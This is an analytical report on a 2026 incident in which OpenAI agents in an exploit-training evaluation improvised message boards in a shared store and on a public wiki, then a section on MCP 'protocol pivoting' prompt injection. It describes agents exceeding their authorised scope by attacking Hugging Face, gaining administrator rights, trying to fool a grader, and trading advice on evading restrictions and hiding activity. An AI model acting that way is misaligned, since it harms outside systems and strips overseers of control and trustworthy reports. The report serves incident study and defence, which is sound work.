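The agents fetched software packages from an internal store. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the first message there to 12 May. An agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach, guessed another agent might have it, and left a note in the store asking for a copy. Other agents found such notes the next day and began writing their own. They used a shared login that OpenAI had given them and didn't exploit any flaw.

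On a diagram of this network, each sandbox connects only to the store, but the store accepted text from every agent and showed it to all the others. In principle, any of the 1,200 agents could therefore read text from any other, which makes 719,400 pairs. METR also found agents passing files through an outside service and through Hugging Face itself, though these channels probably carried a small share of the traffic.

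Agents used the board mostly when they were stuck. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from this unsolved group. Training had also prepared the agents to communicate with each other. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official messaging tool, and it believes that they generalised from this to improvised channels. In some training runs, agents used such channels when the official tool was off, and the training rewarded them for it.

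### Why the board came back

OpenAI removed the first board before the attack on Hugging Face, but it didn't stay away for long.

| Date in 2026 | Response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to the evaluation and its message board, but let the run continue | Heavy traffic from agents put the store out of action on 4 July |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI replaced the store with an empty one, withdrew the shared login from new work and blocked the known routes of attack | Agents opened a new board on 8 July, the day after testing resumed |
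| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access | The same day, agents gained administrator rights over OpenAI's store |
| From 20 July | OpenAI stopped the evaluation, disabled 311 areas of the store that agents had used for messages, and later removed the store from the research environment | The store no longer linked the agents |

Replacing the store on 6 July erased the old messages but didn't restore isolation, because agents could still create entries that other agents could see. They also still had the habit of looking for one another. The agent that started the main new board didn't know that any other board existed, and the research model behind most of the attack had trained during the months when the first board was in use.

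On 19 July, agents running a different model also regained administrator rights, using keys and code that agents from an earlier, separate run had left in the store. Pausing every agent in the earlier run would not have stopped this unless the quarantine also covered the data they had stored.

The alert on 27 June about agents scanning the internal network led responders to the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet understand what the board meant. Better detection alone would therefore not have been enough. Zhan and colleagues cite the incident as a reason for building Airlock, which acts on an alarm automatically.

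OpenAI has since restricted network access, begun isolating or replacing shared services, and extended its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out before they act. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face, but it was assessing its own system and already knew what to look for.

OpenAI also reports preliminary tests in which the instructions and software around its products made models over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure. That may still not be enough for a shared store, because one agent can open a board for all the others. If one agent in 1,000 would do so, about 20 in a group of 20,000 would. After a hundredfold reduction, to one in 100,000, there is still about an 18% chance that at least one agent in the group opens a board.

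### How one agent's discovery reached hundreds

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet and shared them. Early the next day, an agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal internal data. According to OpenAI's timeline, production credentials from that data were on the board 26 minutes later. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined the attack. A restriction on spreading instructions would not have prevented this, because the agents were also passing on secrets, which confidentiality labels are meant to control.

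Every agent could read the board, but some had far more influence than others, which shows how a hub can form even when all agents have the same access. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments between agents while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often delegated parts of them, and in a small random sample, nine of 30 agents had received work that originated with the coordinator.

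The agents also reorganised the network themselves. The list of messages had grown to 14 megabytes, so some agents set up personal mailboxes to make their own messages easier to find. This made communication more selective but added no isolation, because other agents could still look inside the mailboxes. At least one did so and then copied the idea.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another called the activity malicious and did not take part. On a shared board, one agent's refusal does not protect the others, as with Lee and Tiwari's complete message histories.

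### A false belief behind the attack

Within hours of opening the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers to their tasks, but they didn't submit them because they believed a grader would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had not used the intended flaw. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the answers would have earned full marks. The agents spent the following days looking for ways to fool the nonexistent grader, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

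This resembles the case in which every honest agent has read the same misleading page, so even a perfect agreement procedure confirms the error. The agents had drawn their belief from a published paper about ExploitGym, and about 95% of those in the attack ran the same model. They also repeated the belief to newcomers, and one agent included it in the notes it gave the coordinator. It is unclear from METR's evidence how many agents would have reached the same conclusion alone, and therefore how much the links between them contributed.

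The agents did correct some false claims. When one of them predicted the time of the next wave of sandbox resets, others soon saw that the prediction was wrong and said so. They couldn't check the belief about the grader this way, because an agent normally stopped running once it had submitted its answer. Extra links between agents helped to correct only the claims that agents could test against their own experience.

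### Was this an infection?

The agents wrote the messages themselves, with no instruction planted by an outsider, and many already wanted what the board offered. METR had a model classify why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour. It identified interest in the grader as a reason for 97 agents, a wish to help other agents for 21, and a direct assignment from another agent for 25. An agent could have several reasons, and METR did not check the classifications in detail. OpenAI gives the messages more weight. It attributes the incident to the combination of impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that made other models deviate from their goals.

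The 90% figure is not an infection rate, because nearly all the transcripts came from agents that had found the board and don't show what similar agents would have done without it. The agents that found it may also have already been unusually willing to break rules. Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of a text from this prior willingness by planting the text in some runs and leaving it out of others, but an incident has no such comparison.

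The incident does show that an outsider with access to the board could have influenced the agents. Anyone who could write there could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and triggered an action. Some agents then began to sign their messages. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages, but METR found one agent that appeared to act on a signature without checking it. The keys were also not linked to any trusted authority, so a signature proved only that a message came from the same sender as earlier messages signed with the same key.

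### A message board on a public website

OpenAI could rebuild its own store, but agents had also been using a website that belonged to someone else. *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark), summarises a Reuters report of 4 September 2026 on the case. In late August, the researchers Sydney Von Arx, who heads the non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd searched the internet for traces of unauthorised agents. They found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, dating back to May, on DseWiki, a small German-language wiki for programmers. The agents had exchanged advice on cheating at their tasks, getting round OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they did.

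Some of the evidence linking these agents to OpenAI is weak. They used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", which anyone could choose, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI shares with many other customers. Stronger evidence is that OpenAI had reportedly known about the activity for weeks without disclosing it. Reuters' sources also said that other departments had resisted a deeper internal investigation, which OpenAI denies.

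In June, the wiki's administrator began deleting the pages in alphabetical order. Agents made backup copies, and on 19 June one left a message directing readers to a page whose name began with three Zs, near the end of the alphabet. As with OpenAI's store, removing messages didn't remove the channel. But OpenAI didn't control this site, so it could only block its own agents from writing to outside pages. Other companies may face the same problem, since METR notes reports of improvised boards among their agents too.

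A public board also removes the boundary between entry agents and the rest. Anyone can edit a wiki, so every agent that reads messages there may be reading text written by an outsider. GeekPark suggests that agents from other companies could also pick up instructions from such pages while browsing. This is possible in principle, but the article names no agent that did so.

### When a request comes from a trusted colleague

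In October 2026, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, demonstrated attacks that used planted instructions against systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, the software companies Weaviate and Rapid7, the French government's digital service and the US federal government. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the attacks in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*.

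The attacks use links that the designers intended, but those links carry more authority than they should. One agent reads a malicious instruction in outside content and passes it to a second agent as an ordinary task. The second agent might have rejected the same request from outside the system, but it accepts the request from another agent inside it. In some cases, the request then reached internal services that outsiders can't contact directly. Many of these systems connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. An MCP server may hold passwords for internal services (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*), so a request that reaches it can do more than the agent that sent it could do alone.

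Mohiuddin calls this "protocol pivoting" because the instruction enters through one protocol and exploits trust in another. Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec regards it as a form of prompt injection. For containment, the name matters less than the fact that untrusted text becomes trusted along the way, which Peters-Gill and colleagues called boundary laundering.

The two accounts describe two flaws in software that connects agents to tools. The more serious one, in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, scored 8 out of 10 for severity. A redirect could send the server to internal addresses it should not have contacted. Google fixed this by restricting which addresses the server may contact. The other flaw, in a Rapid7 tool, scored 2.7 and also has a fix. These fixes limit what a misled agent can reach, but another agent's request may still mislead it.

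The demonstrations show that such paths exist in software from large organisations. They are weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed, because neither account gives the number of attempts or names the models. Neither account describes an attacker using these paths against a real victim, so these are not confirmed infections in deployed systems.

Antipov recommends treating messages from other agents as untrusted input and requiring separate authorisation for sensitive actions. An operator can apply both rules without knowing how likely an attack is. But the rules would not have kept OpenAI's agents apart, because a check on messages between known agents doesn't cover a channel the operator doesn't know about.
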